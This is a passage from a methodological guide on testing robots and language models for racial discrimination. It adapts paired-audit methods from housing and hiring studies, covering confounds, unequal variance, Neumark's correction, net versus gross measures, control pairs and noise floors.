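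### Replaying one component

Suppose the physical robot waits less often for the Black visitor, and both the detector and the language model are under suspicion. If the robot's software records what passes between its components, the tester can rerun the decision and change the input to one component at a time. In simplified form, the robot's choice depends on two things that both come from the same picture:

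action = planner(model's answer to the caption, detector's output)

The tester can feed the planner the detector's output for the white visitor together with the model's answer to the Black visitor's caption, or the other way round. No real visitor would produce these mixtures, but they separate the two causes. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Detector's output from | Caption from | Robot waits |
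|---|---|---|
| White visitor | White visitor | 90% |
| White visitor | Black visitor | 85% |
| Black visitor | White visitor | 65% |
| Black visitor | Black visitor | 60% |

Changing only the caption lowers the share of trials in which the robot waits by 5 percentage points, and changing only the detector's output lowers it by 25. Together they account for the full gap of 30, so repairing the detector would remove most of it. Separate effects don't always add up to the full gap. If the robot waited in only 40 percent of the trials in the last row, each fault would be increasing the other's effect, and repairing either one would narrow the gap by more than its separate effect.

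The tester can narrow down the source of the problem on the language side by keeping the Black visitor's caption and changing one word. If replacing "loitering" with "standing" makes the robot wait, the captioning step introduced the problem. Each combination needs many runs because a model's output can vary for the same input.

A replay is reliable only until the robot acts differently from the original. If the original robot drove on and the replayed one waits, the next recorded picture shows the doorway from a place the replayed robot never reached. To avoid this, the tester can replay each decision separately or continue the run in a simulator that generates pictures from the robot's new position.

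Testers have fewer places to intervene in a vision-language-action model, since it may produce neither a caption nor a list of detected people. Changing the visitor in the picture can show that the model responds to appearance, but not whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and still had the robot go first.

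## Confounds: differences between trials that are not discrimination

A replay can trace a gap in treatment to one of the robot's components, but the original cause may be outside the robot. If the Black visitor walked a little more slowly, or arrived after a lamp had failed, a robot that ignores race could still treat the two visitors differently. Such a difference between trials is a confound if it occurs more often with one group; otherwise it only adds chance variation.

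The scenes that reveal discrimination best are also the most sensitive to small confounds. When researchers time the visitor's arrival so that the robot waits in about half of trials, neither action is strongly favoured, and a minor difference can determine which one the robot takes. For example, over four metres, a visitor walking at 1.2 metres per second arrives a quarter of a second later than one walking at 1.3. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, credits the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman with the same point about hiring. Once two applicants match on the main qualifications, a trait that barely matters can produce a large bias.

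| Difference between trials | Remedy in a live test | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Height and build | Match each pair; use several testers per group | Disappears if all figures share one body |
| Gait and speed | Mark the path; set the pace with a beat in an earpiece | Disappears if all figures share one animation |
| Gaze and posture | Give testers a fixed point to look at | Disappears, as for gait |
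| Clothing | Rotate the same outfits among all testers | Disappears if figures swap outfits |
| Testers' expectations | Don't tell testers the hypothesis | Disappears |
| Lighting and floor | Fix the lamps, dry the floor, run both halves of a pair close together | Disappears unless researchers vary them |
| Battery charge and sensor drift | Balance the order; recharge and recalibrate on a schedule | Disappears unless the simulator models them |
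| Order of arrival | Randomise which tester goes first | Disappears if each run starts from the same saved state |
| The robot's memory of the first tester | Reset the robot between testers | Disappears only with the same reset |
| Rendering quality | Does not arise | Appears: use several figures per group and check them against photographs |

### Differences between testers

Even large studies match live testers on only a few traits. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, notes that HUD's 2000 study matched testers' own traits only on sex and age. To check whether the unmatched traits mattered, the study also recorded testers' real education, income and experience of looking for a home. Earlier research had found mixed evidence that testers' own traits affect their treatment in hiring, and little evidence that they do in housing. For a doorway test,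 the traits to record are height, shoulder width, stride length and usual walking speed.

A script can remove much of the remaining difference. In the Portland crossing experiment, Goddard and colleagues had each man turn slightly towards the traffic and make eye contact with the driver if he could. They cued him when the cars passed a mark about 300 feet away. At the hospital door, the cue can come when the robot crosses a line on the floor. The script should also specify where the tester looks, because a vision-language model may interpret a visitor who looks at the robot as offering to let it pass. The tester could look at the door handle, which is easier to repeat than eye contact with a robot.

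Researchers may want to discard trials in which the tester walked too fast or too slowly. They should judge the tester's speed only from the part of the walk before the robot first changes speed. After that point, the tester may have slowed down because of the robot, and discarding the trial would then remove an effect the test is meant to measure.

Clothing can matter as much as race. In the Brisbane bus experiment, wearing a suit nearly doubled Black testers' success. Dark cloth also reflects less of a laser scanner's light, so clothes can affect a robot's sensors as well as its language model. Identical outfits help, but a garment may still fit one tester better or stand out more against a particular wall. Researchers can avoid linking any outfit to one group by having every tester wear each of several outfits equally often.

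An experiment with one tester per group cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the individual, however closely the testers are matched. The Las Vegas crossing experiment in *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) used one white woman and one Black woman. If drivers treated them differently, the cause could be race or any other difference between the two women, and more crossings by the same women would not settle which.

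Results from individual pairs show how much this can matter. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) lists the outcomes of three hiring audits pair by pair. In one Denver pair, only the white tester got the job in 5 of 18 audits. In another, only the Black tester got it in 10 of 53. The reverse never happened in either pair, so a study that had used just one of them would have reached a confident and possibly wrong conclusion. In Washington, by contrast, only the white tester got the job in 46 audits and only the Black tester in 14. All five Washington pairs favoured the white tester, so one unusual person can't explain the result.

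Suppose testers' personal quirks affect how often the robot waits for them, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across testers. With one tester per group, quirks alone would commonly produce a gap of around 14 points between the groups (10 × √2), however many trials the researchers ran. With eight testers per group, the typical gap falls to 5 points (10 × √(2/8)).

Varying the pairs also keeps a mismatch between two testers from affecting the whole study. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers to bargain at 153 dealerships around Chicago and paired each white man with several partners. The testers also wore similar sportswear, arrived in similar rented cars and spent two days learning a script that included how long to stay silent.

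### What testers expect

A tester who expects the robot to cut in front may slow down by half a step and cause the robot to cut in. Heckman and Siegelman raised a similar worry about the Urban Institute's hiring audits. According to Neumark, the institute told its testers during training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". In Portland, the testers were members of the research team.

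Ayres and Siegelman told their testers only that the study was about how sellers negotiate. The testers did not know that it concerned discrimination, or that someone else would visit the same dealership. Researchers at the hospital can truthfully tell testers that they are studying how the robot behaves at doorways. Extra trials with trolleys, crutches and different clothes make it less obvious that the study is about race. At the end, the researchers should explain the full purpose and ask each tester what they had guessed, to check whether those who guessed correctly walked differently.

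The car study also recorded the dealer's first offer, which testers could hardly influence because it came before any bargaining. First offers were about $935 higher for Black men than for white men, and final offers were about $1,100 higher. Most of the gap therefore existed before the testers' bargaining manner could have had much effect. A doorway test can likewise record the robot's first change of speed as a secondary outcome, since it comes before the visitor has anything to react to.

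These measures reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Race effects on eBay* (2015) notes that in live tests such as the car study, a difference in demeanour that correlates with race could still be the true cause. The eBay study avoided this problem by showing a photograph of a hand holding a card. A robot test can also use recorded images, but it then can't measure whether the robot waits for a person who is physically present.

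### Drift and order

Conditions also change during a day of testing. The battery runs down, sensors warm up, sunlight moves across the floor and a cleaner may mop it. A robot with a weak battery may brake or accelerate differently, and a wet floor can lengthen its stopping distance. If white testers work in the morning and Black testers in the afternoon, these changes become confounds.

The car study found this kind of drift. Dealers' markups fell by about 0.04 percentage points a day during the study. The first tester in a pair also received offers about $200 higher than the second, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. If white men had always gone first, the order could have hidden about $200 of the gap. Ayres and Siegelman chose at random who went first, so the order effect affected both groups. They also controlled for order, date and each tester's experience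 in their analysis.

If testers simply alternate, with a white tester always first and a Black tester second, the Black tester always meets a robot with slightly less charge. The order white, Black, Black, white corrects this because both testers then have the same average place in the sequence. Researchers can run trials in blocks of four and choose at random which group begins each block. They should also log battery charge and light level for every trial, and measure the distance to a fixed board each morning and evening to detect sensor drift.

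### The robot's memory of the first tester

The Portland researchers could send the next pedestrian after a minute or two because new drivers had usually arrived by then. But a delivery robot is the same decision-maker each time, so the first meeting can affect the second. A record of the first meeting may still be in the model's prompt. The controller may still be using the model's last answer. The robot's map may now mark the doorway as busy, or its tracking software may mistake the second tester for the first.

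Randomising the order does not solve this problem. Suppose that a robot would wait for 80 percent of white visitors and 60 percent of Black visitors if it met each of them fresh. With memory, it repeats its previous action in half of all second meetings and decides afresh in the other half. A Black visitor who comes second then gets a wait 70 percent of the time, and so does a white visitor who comes second:

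| | Comes first | Comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White visitor | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Black visitor | 60% | 70% | 65% |

The average gap is 10 points, though the true gap is 20. Comparing only first meetings recovers the full difference but discards half the data.

HUD's 2000 study dealt with agents' memory by leaving time between visits, which Ross gives as one to six hours for rentals and one to four days for homes for sale. A longer interval makes the agent less likely to connect the two visits but gives someone else more time to take the home. Researchers can avoid this trade-off with a robot by restoring its software to a saved state, clearing the prompt history and returning it to the same starting position. They should then check that the robot waits equally often in first and second meetings, because some stored information may survive a restart.

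A robot on a real ward meets one visitor after another without being reset, so researchers should also run a separate series of trials with its memory left on. If the robot waits less often for Black visitors after one of them has blocked its path, its memory is a cause of discrimination rather than a confound.

### What simulation adds

Simulation removes most of these problems, but the simulated figures may not be equally well made. If an artist spent more time on the light-skinned figures, the dark-skinned ones may have flatter faces or respond less realistically to light. The robot's detector could then miss the dark-skinned figures more often because they are poorer imitations of people.

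Giving one simulated body two skin textures keeps the shape and movement the same, but the textures can differ in quality. Researchers should use several figures per group and ask people to rate how realistic each one looks. They should also compare the detector's miss rates on the figures with those on real photographs. If a gap between groups appears only with the simulated figures, the simulator is the likely cause. A model may also recognise a simulated scene as a test. Better rendering would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

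### The Heckman and Siegelman critique

Most of these remedies aim to make the two groups the same on average in everything except race. In 1993, Heckman and Siegelman showed that this is not enough, because the groups can still differ in variance, meaning how widely their members spread around the average. Unequal variance can create a gap or hide one.

Suppose that the robot combines everything it senses at the doorway into a score and waits if the score exceeds a threshold. The scene determines part of the score. The rest varies from meeting to meeting with things the researchers don't control, such as small changes in a tester's pace. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

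share of meetings in which the robot waits = Φ((average score − threshold) ÷ standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let both groups' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The robot applies the same threshold to everyone:

| Threshold | Robot waits for group A | Robot waits for group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little reason to wait) | 15.9% | 25.2% |
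| 0 (evenly balanced) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −1 (strong reason to wait) | 84.1% | 74.8% |

With the threshold at 1, the robot waits only when the score is unusually high. This happens more often with group B because its scores are more spread out. With the threshold at −1, the robot goes first only when the score is unusually low, which also happens more often with group B. The same robot therefore seems to favour group B when the visitor arrives late and group A when the visitor arrives early, though it treats a given score the same way whoever the visitor is.

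Unequal variance can also hide real bias. Suppose the robot subtracts half a point from every group B score. With the threshold at 1, a group B visitor now needs an original score above 1.5, which is one of that group's standard deviations above its average. The robot waits for 15.9 percent of both groups, and the test shows no difference. With the threshold at −1, the same penalty means the robot waits for only 63.1 percent of group B, 21 percentage points less than for group A.

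Heckman used this argument against the hiring audits. Researchers who match applicants have to choose a level of qualification, and that level determines how much an employer must assume about what the application leaves out. He concluded that the gaps in Chicago, Washington and Denver might result from the chosen level, and that audit studies rarely reported it. Neumark accepts the logic but points out that nobody knows whether the level in those studies was high or low compared with real applicants, or which group varied more. The gaps could therefore be misleading, but the critique does not show that they are, or in which direction.

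With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, unequal variance alone cannot produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points. Neumark found false gaps of about that size, in both directions, in data simulated with those standard deviations. In the Brisbane bus experiment, the gap between white and Black testers in casual clothes was 36 points, which unequal variance alone could produce only if the standard deviations differed far more.

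Researchers who test robots can partly correct for unequal variance by adjusting the scene, which those who test employers can seldom do. In this example, if the scene is balanced so that the robot waits in half of all meetings, counting both groups together, the false gap is zero and any real bias shows up in the right direction. This works only if the scores are spread symmetrically around their average, so it is safer to test easy and difficult scenes as well as balanced ones. A gap that reverses between the easy and difficult scenes suggests unequal variance, although bias may be present too.

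### Neumark's correction

Neumark shows how to separate bias from unequal variance when a study varies something that affects the decision. In the doorway example, that could be the visitor's head start, meaning how much sooner than the robot they reach the door. For the two groups,

group A: share = Φ(β × head start − c)

group B: share = Φ((β × head start − c + γ) ÷ σ)

Here β is the effect of the head start on the score, c is the threshold, γ is the bias and σ is group B's standard deviation relative to group A's. If every trial uses the same head start, we cannot tell whether a gap between the groups comes from γ or σ. With several head starts we can tell them apart, because a larger σ weakens the effect of any given change in the scene.

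In the earlier example with a half-point penalty, moving from the difficult scene to the easy one raises group A's share from 15.9 to 84.1 percent. On the bell curve, that is a move from −1 to 1, or 2 units. Group B's share rises from 15.9 to 63.1 percent, a move from −1 to 0.33, or 1.33 units. Dividing 2 by 1.33 gives σ = 1.5. Multiplying group B's positions by 1.5 gives −1.5 and 0.5, each half a point below group A's, so γ = −0.5. This matches the penalty in both scenes, even though the raw gap in the difficult scene was zero. With real data, researchers estimate all the quantities together, using a statistical model called a heteroskedastic probit.

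The correction assumes that the decision follows a threshold rule, that the uncontrolled part of the score follows a bell curve (or another distribution the researchers specify), and that the head start affects both groups' underlying scores equally. The last assumption would fail if the robot systematically underestimated how fast Black visitors were walking.

Researchers can test that assumption if they vary two or more things, such as the head start and the width of the doorway. If unequal variance is the only reason for a weaker response, all their effects should be weaker by the same factor. Passing this test supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. In one set of Neumark's simulations, a false assumption made real discrimination look larger but did not make it appear where there was none. This result held only when the threshold equalled the average score.

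Few hiring studies have the necessary data, because researchers usually make all their applicants equally qualified. Lecture slides by Heckman (2021) describe an age-discrimination study that varied applicants' qualifications. Each employer was randomly assigned either all high-skilled or all low-skilled applicants. The high-skilled résumés listed five of seven possible skills, chosen at random, and every low-skilled résumé contained two typing errors. A doorway test can get similar data more easily by varying when the tester sets off.

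Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé study also varied qualifications, so Neumark could apply the correction to it. Without the correction, an African-American name lowered the callback rate by an estimated 3 percentage points or so. The corrected estimates ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on which applicants and other characteristics he included. Unequal variance seemed to have hidden part of the discrimination, although the estimated difference in variance was not statistically significant.

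### What happened to earlier findings

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten studies that had suitable data, six on hiring and four on rented housing. All seven housing estimates still showed significant discrimination. The hiring studies had produced 13 estimates, all of which originally showed discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. Some of the hiring results, in percentage points, were:

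| Country and group | Original gap | Corrected gap | Group's spread relative to the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Turkish applicants | −8.2 | +4.4, not significant | 0.49 |
| Sweden, Middle Eastern applicants | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 | −47.6 | 1.59 |
| Canada, Pakistani applicants | −7.3 | −7.6, not significant | 0.97 |
| Malaysia, Malay applicants compared with Chinese | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |
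| United States, African-American names | −3.0 | −7.0, weakly significant | 1.26 |

The count of six out of 13 makes the evidence look weaker than it is. For Pakistani applicants in Canada, the estimated gap barely changed, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The estimate for Greek applicants grew larger but also lost statistical significance. The correction made both results less precise without contradicting them. Four other estimates changed sign, which is a more serious challenge. The Malaysian result implies that Malay applicants varied only about a ninth as much as Chinese applicants in everything the résumés left out. That is hard to believe, so one of the assumptions may have failed there, although the data passed the test for equal effects.

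Neumark and Rich suggest that housing results held up better than hiring results because a landlord cares mainly about whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show, while an employer has to guess at much more. A robot at a doorway is like the landlord in that most of what should matter, such as the visitor's position and speed, is visible. But the robot has to measure those things, and it may measure them more accurately for some people than for others.

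### When the variance belongs to the robot

Neumark and Rich regard the part of a gap that comes from unequal variance as an artefact of study design. It arises because the test applicants all have similar qualifications, and it would vanish if they were as varied as real applicants. The same reasoning applies to variation in how testers walk. If the Black testers in a study happen to keep a less steady pace than the white testers, the resulting gap is not evidence of how the robot treats Black visitors in general.

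When a difference in variance comes from the robot's own perception, applying Neumark's correction and reporting no bias would leave a real fault out of the results. Suppose that all the testers walk identically, but in dim light the robot's camera judges distance less accurately for darker-skinned visitors, and for that reason alone their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. In the easy scene, the robot goes ahead of 25.2 percent of them, compared with 15.9 percent of other visitors. Real visitors would face the same difference, because the camera is part of the robot.

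The same fault would make the robot wait more often for darker-skinned visitors in the difficult scene, so the overall effect depends on which scenes are common. Researchers can record how early or late real visitors reach the door and weight the test scenes to match. If the robot has good reason to wait in most real meetings, the less accurate measurements will mainly harm the people they affect. Researchers should also report the gap for each level of difficulty, because gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in a weighted average.

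To find out where the variance comes from, researchers can compare the robot's measurements with those of an outside camera. The camera shows how much the testers' true pace and arrival time varied, and the difference between its record and the robot's is the robot's error. If the two sources are independent,

variance of the score = variance from testers + variance from perception

In the example, the total variance is 1 for group A and 2.25 for group B, the squares of the standard deviations. The extra 1.25 could come from either source:

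| | From testers, A and B | From perception, A and B | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5 and 1.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Retrain the testers or adjust for their measured pace |
| Case 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.75 | Report the gap and repair the robot |

Adjusting for each tester's measured pace removes the first kind of variance but leaves the second in the result. Neumark's correction can't separate the two, because σ combines them.

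The two sources are harder to separate once the tester and the robot start reacting to each other. A robot that can't locate a tester precisely may hesitate, which can make the tester hesitate too. The outside camera would then record an unsteady walk. Researchers should measure each tester's pace before the robot first changes speed, and treat any later unsteadiness as part of the outcome.

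## Separating group effects from random variation

Even after researchers have dealt with every confound they can find, the robot may wait for a visitor on one run and go ahead of the same visitor on the next. A language model usually picks each word of its answer at random from the likelier ones, so two identical requests can return "wait" and "proceed". Camera images and laser readings contain small errors that change from moment to moment. A wheel may also slip and leave the robot a few centimetres out of place, which can change its next decision in a close case.

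If the robot waits with probability p in a given scene, two runs with the same visitor will differ with probability

chance discordance = 2 × p × (1 − p)

because either run can be the one in which it waits. For a robot that waits 95 percent of the time, this comes to 9.5 percent. For one that waits half the time, it is 50 percent, so the balanced scenes that are best at revealing bias can also produce the most accidental differences. One discordant pair therefore proves very little.

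### Gross and net measures

Suppose researchers run 200 doorway pairs, each in a slightly different scene, and get these results:

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits only for the group A visitor | 24 | 12% |
| Robot waits only for the group B visitor | 10 | 5% |
| Robot treats both alike | 166 | 83% |

If group A is the majority, the gross measure is the share of pairs that favour its member, 12 percent. The net measure subtracts the 5 percent of pairs that favour group B, which leaves 7 percent. Total discordance, the share of pairs that differ in either direction, is 17 percent. The National Research Council's workshop report on housing tests uses "gross" for both the first and the third figures, so it helps to check which one a study means.

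The gross measure is above zero even for a robot that ignores group membership, because chance accounts for some of the 24 pairs. HUD's *Annex 3*, the statistical annex to its 2000 housing study, explains that testing whether a gross measure exceeds zero is meaningless, since a single case proves that it does. The part due to chance can be very large. *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* (Pitingolo and Ross, 2015) reports that the gross measure in home sales tests was often 30 to 40 percentage points above the net measure.

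Researchers can test whether the net measure differs from zero with the kind of paired statistic that separated Robot A from Robot B. If each of the 34 discordant pairs were equally likely to favour A or B, 24 or more would favour A about 1.2 percent of the time. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction raises the probability to 2.4 percent. HUD used this calculation, called a sign test, for its smaller samples.

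Subtracting the pairs that favour group B from those that favour group A removes chance differences only if every pair that favours group B is an accident and accidents favour both groups equally often. Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003) give reasons to doubt the first assumption in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, a volume of HUD's 2000 study. A minority landlord may prefer tenants of the same group, or an agent may think minority customers need extra help. In such cases, the net measure subtracts real differences in treatment along with the accidents.

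They therefore treat the gross measure as an upper limit on discrimination and the net measure as a lower one, but neither limit is strict. Chance can hide discrimination from the gross measure, for example when a robot that was about to cut in front of a visitor stops because of a false sensor reading. The net measure can be too high if the two groups of testers also differ in some other way, such as walking speed.

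The net measure is most misleading when a bias changes direction between scenes. Suppose the robot favours group A at the ward door and group B at the loading bay, perhaps because the language model takes group A visitors for patients' relatives and group B visitors for staff at work:

| Scene | Favours A | Favours B | Net measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward door, 100 pairs | 20 | 4 | +16% |
| Loading bay, 100 pairs | 4 | 20 | −16% |
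| Both, 200 pairs | 24 | 24 | 0% |

The gross measure is still 12 percent, but the net measure makes the robot look unbiased. A real model, GPT-3.5, behaved like this in the tests by Azeem and colleagues. It chose nondisabled people to carry a box and disabled people to receive help in a hotel, and the average of those two differences between the groups is almost exactly zero.

In paired tests of housing discrimination against Asians and Pacific Islanders, Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003) found that agents consistently favoured the white renter in 21.5 percent of tests, about the same level as for Black and Hispanic renters. But Asian and Pacific Islander renters seemed to have the advantage in inspecting homes, and the net measure for the whole visit was not significantly different from zero. Researchers should report the net measure separately for each kind of scene and each outcome before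 combining the results.

### Same-group control pairs

Researchers can measure chance differences directly by running pairs in which both visitors belong to the same group. Suppose such control pairs turn out discordant 9 percent of the time at the hospital doorway. Accidents should favour the first and the second visitor equally often, so chance alone would produce about 4.5 percent in each direction. For 200 pairs, that gives:

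| Result | Expected from chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 9 | 24 |
| Favours B | 9 | 10 |
| Alike | 182 | 166 |

Ten pairs favour group B, about as many as chance would produce, so there is no sign of bias in that direction. The pairs favouring group A exceed the chance figure by 15, or 7.5 percent of all pairs, which is close to the net measure of 7 percent. Here the controls support the net measure and show that the gross measure of 12 percent is too high.

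A single pair is weak evidence on its own. About nine of the 24 pairs that favour group A are probably accidents, and there is no way to tell from the results which nine. If a group B visitor complains about one of these meetings, there is roughly a three in eight chance that the cause was an accident rather than bias. The control rate is also an estimate. If it came from 200 control pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6 and 14 percent.

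Controls are most valuable when the net measure fails to detect bias. In the example with two doors, the biases cancelled out, but the robot treated the visitors differently in 48 of 200 pairs, or 24 percent. That is well above the 9 percent rate in control pairs, which is a clear sign that group affected the robot's behavior in at least some cases.

Finding no more total discordance than in the controls does not rule out bias either. Suppose that in a balanced scene the robot waits for 53.5 percent of group A visitors and 46.5 percent of group B visitors. It will treat the two visitors differently in 50.2 percent of pairs from different groups and 49.8 percent of pairs from the same group. The seven-point bias raises total discordance by less than half a point. Only the direction of the differences would reveal it, so researchers need to compare both total discordance and direction.

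The control pairs must also resemble the test pairs. A paired test compares two different people, so a control that sends the same person twice leaves out the variation between individuals and underestimates the differences that arise by chance. A better control uses two people from the same group, matched as carefully as the testers from different groups. Some control pairs should come from each group, because the robot may be less consistent with one of them, as explained in the discussion of unequal variance.

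### HUD's three-visit tests

HUD tried same-race controls on human agents in 2001, after participants in the National Research Council's workshop recommended them. In these triad tests, three people asked about the same home, two of them of the same race. Turner and colleagues ran 69 rental and 66 sales triads with Black and white testers in Baltimore, and 73 rental and 65 sales triads with Hispanic and white testers in Miami.

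Civil rights groups that collect evidence against particular landlords usually send the minority tester between two white ones. Turner and colleagues had the two testers of the same race make the last two visits. A longer gap between those visits would have left more time for an apartment to be rented, so comparing them would have overstated random variation. The first two visits also formed an ordinary minority-white pair, which the researchers could still use if the third visit did not take place. A white tester went first in half of the triads and a minority tester in the other half.

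Some of the rental results were:

| City and outcome | White tester favoured | Minority tester favoured | Second of two same-race testers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, number of homes recommended | 31.4% | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Baltimore, asked to complete an application | 10.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |
| Miami, number of homes recommended | 34.2% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| Miami, shown similar homes | 12.3% | 1.4% | 11.0% |

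The last column counts differences in one direction only, so it is comparable with the column before it, not with total discordance. If agents favoured the first and second testers equally often, they recommended different numbers of homes to the two testers in about 60 percent of same-race pairs in Baltimore.

For most outcomes, agents favoured the minority tester about as often as they favoured one tester over another of the same race. Turner and colleagues concluded that most, if not all, of the treatment favouring minority testers was random, and that the net measure was a reasonable estimate of discrimination. They called the result preliminary because the samples were small.

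In each city, one rental outcome did not fit the pattern. Baltimore agents asked Black renters to complete an application far more often than chance would explain, so it would be wrong to subtract those cases as random. In Miami, agents appeared by the net measure to discriminate against Hispanic renters when showing similar homes, but same-race testers were treated differently nearly as often, so random variation could account for almost all of the difference. Of the 36 such comparisons across the two cities, about two would be significant by chance. The Baltimore result is harder to dismiss because it rests on 20 tests against 6.

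Pitingolo and Ross later cited the pilot as support for the net measure because it produced no evidence that the measure understated discrimination. Their reading is fair, but with about 70 triads per city, the pilot could easily have missed a modest effect.

In the Baltimore triads, agents gave the second of the two same-race testers better news about the advertised apartment in 14.5 percent of tests, but favoured the Black tester over the white one in only 7.3 percent. The difference was not statistically significant in the final results. When it appeared in the preliminary figures, HUD suggested that agents who saw a Black and a white customer in quick succession might take more care to treat them alike. If so, same-race pairs overstate the chance differences in Black-white pairs. A robot that is reset between visitors cannot adjust in this way.

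### Controls on a robot

When a test uses only text or recorded images, researchers can run as many control pairs as real ones, or more, because another request to a language model costs a fraction of a cent. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 responses and paid less than $15 to the companies that hosted some of the models. A third visit to a landlord, by contrast, costs as much as either of the first two.

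Researchers can also repeat a discordant pair, which is impossible with a landlord. If the robot waited only for the white visitor in one recorded scene, they can replay that scene 100 times with each visitor. A result of 52 waits for one visitor and 49 for the other would suggest that the original difference was random, while 90 and 20 would show a large and repeatable difference in that scene. Each repeat on the physical robot takes two testers a few minutes, so researchers would have to choose which scenes to repeat.

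Identical requests can get different answers even when a model is set to pick words without randomness. Most models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they pick each word, and at temperature 0 they should always pick the most likely one. But computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and the order can depend on which other requests the machine is processing at the time. If "wait" and "proceed" are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent one model the same request three times at temperature 0 and got two different actions. Young and Matthews cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs that were supposed to be identical.

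If a model always gave the same output for the same request, control pairs made by repeating a request would show no discordance, and every difference between two visitors would look like discrimination. But any small change to the input can change a close decision, even if it has nothing to do with group. In five of the combinations of model and task that Morla and colleagues tested, the model gave the same score on every repeat but still scored some names differently, though no group did consistently better or worse. Researchers should therefore include control pairs that differ in something other than group, such as two names from the same group or two different coats.

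Young and Matthews' results show why the second name matters. Google's Gemma 3 model rated pain 0.133 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale for patients from other groups than for a white man called Greg Baker. The difference was only 0.010 when the comparison was with Todd Walsh, another white man with the same symptoms. If the test had used only Greg Baker, a quirk of his name would have looked like a small bias against white men.

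### A noise floor in practice

Young and Matthews's audit, published in November 2026, is a good example of how to report chance variation, although it did not involve robots. In the first part, they gave four publicly downloadable models six descriptions of patients in acute pain and asked them to rate the pain and recommend a painkiller. They described each patient as Black, white, Hispanic or Asian and as a man or a woman, either explicitly or through a name, and compared the responses for each version with those for the white man.

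They also asked each question again with nothing changed except the seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. The share of these repeats that gave a different answer is the noise floor. When the text stated the patient's race and sex, the recommendation changed between a strong opioid and something else in these shares of pairs:

| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different patient, same seed | Different patient, new seed |
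|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

Two requests with the same seed share much of their randomness, while the noise floor comes from requests with different seeds. Comparing the first two columns would therefore wrongly suggest that changing the patient's race or sex made the models more consistent. The last column is the fair comparison, and it is only slightly above the noise floor.

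The same applies in a doorway simulator, where researchers can give both visitors identical sensor errors. This makes real differences easier to detect, but the visitors in each control pair must then have identical errors too.

The second part covered 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by a clinician. None of the audit's 1,386 comparisons between patients remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Changing the patient altered the answer more often than repeating the question did, but the difference was typically only half a percentage point and never more than 4.2 points.

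This is good evidence against large differences in those tasks, but weaker evidence against small ones that consistently favour the same group. When the researchers corrected only for the comparisons within each configuration, six differences remained statistically significant, and all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men when it reasoned before answering. The first part of the audit was also too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

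### Comparing more than two groups

Many tests of language models compare several groups at once and report the spread, the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. Morla and colleagues found that they had misused this measure in an early draft. Their benchmark gives a model six versions of an invented job applicant, borrower or patient, each with a name that suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. They divided the spread across the six scores by the typical difference between two runs of the same request, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as a substantial disparity.

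Six scores spread more widely than two even if all of them come from the same distribution, because there are more chances of an unusually high or low one. The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Pick any value x on the scale. The spread covers x unless all the scores fall on the same side of it. If F is the probability that one score falls below x, then all k scores fall below it with probability Fᵏ and above it with probability (1 − F)ᵏ. Adding up over every x gives

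expected spread of k scores = ∫ [1 − Fᵏ − (1 − F)ᵏ] dx

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and its average size is 2σ ÷ √π, or 1.128σ. With six scores, the highest is on average 1.267σ above the mean and the lowest 1.267σ below it, so the expected spread is 2.534σ. The ratio is

2.534 ÷ 1.128 ≈ 2.25

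Nearly all of the 2.4 in the early draft was therefore an effect of comparing six scores with two. The factor grows with the number of groups:

| Groups | Expected spread, in standard deviations | Ratio to a two-run difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.693 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.059 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.534 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem. If a robot does not discriminate and waits for 90 percent of visitors regardless of their group, two runs will differ 18 percent of the time. Among six visitors from six groups, at least one will be treated differently from another 47 percent of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

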